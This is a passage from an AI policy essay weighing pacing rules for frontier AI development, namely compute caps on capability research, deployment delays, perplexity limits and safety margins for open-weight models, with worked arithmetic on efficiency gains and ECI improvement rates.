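Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, argues that a good rule would restrict AI research itself, and calls limits on which models a company may create "a fundamentally bad way to do pacing". He prefers a cap on computing power. Larsen and Dean's version limits the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments behind both. This limit would slow the build-up of unused research that a perplexity limit allows.

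Compute caps weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 60% of its computing power to 15%, and the efficiency of its methods doubles every year. After two years, the smaller share would achieve as much as the larger one had, even if the company bought no new processors. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap, because finding better methods also takes computation, but the cap would still have to tighten over time. Auditors would also have to separate research from ordinary service, which can be difficult because both often consist of running a model on long tasks. Records of a customer's coding sessions, for example, might later become training data.

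Stein-Perlman's second choice is a delay before deployment. If the delay applies only to public release, it mostly gives testers more time. The best closed models improve by 16.6 ECI points a year, so a six-month delay would leave the company's public model about 8 points behind its best one, but the company could already be using the better model for research.

A delay that also covers internal use would slow research. If a company uses each generation of models to help build the next and produces one every four months, waiting two months before using each generation would lengthen the cycle to six months and cut the pace by a third. The rule would have to define "use" clearly, since researchers have to run a model to test it.

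These rules could work alongside a perplexity limit. Larsen and colleagues say perplexity limits could be one part of their ideal set of rules, and consider them harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. Manheim also thinks a rule that covers only pretraining is insufficient, and would first stop all training until developers agree on rules. Stein-Perlman says any temporary rule faces the difficulty that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A limit with a safety condition could therefore become permanent, or companies could weaken the condition.

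### Models that anyone can modify

All of these rules can restrain open-weight models only before release. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw or change a model if someone finds a dangerous way to use it. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can fine-tune the model, attach better software or let it reason for longer, whichever rule the developer followed during training. The s1 experiment showed that this can take little computation.

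A score limit for open weights should therefore include a margin for later improvements. If other people could raise a released model's ECI at Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, the model would have to start about 14 points below a dangerous level to stay under it for two years. Ivanov's rate comes from successive models, many built on different base models, so it is only a rough guide to how much people can improve a single set of weights.
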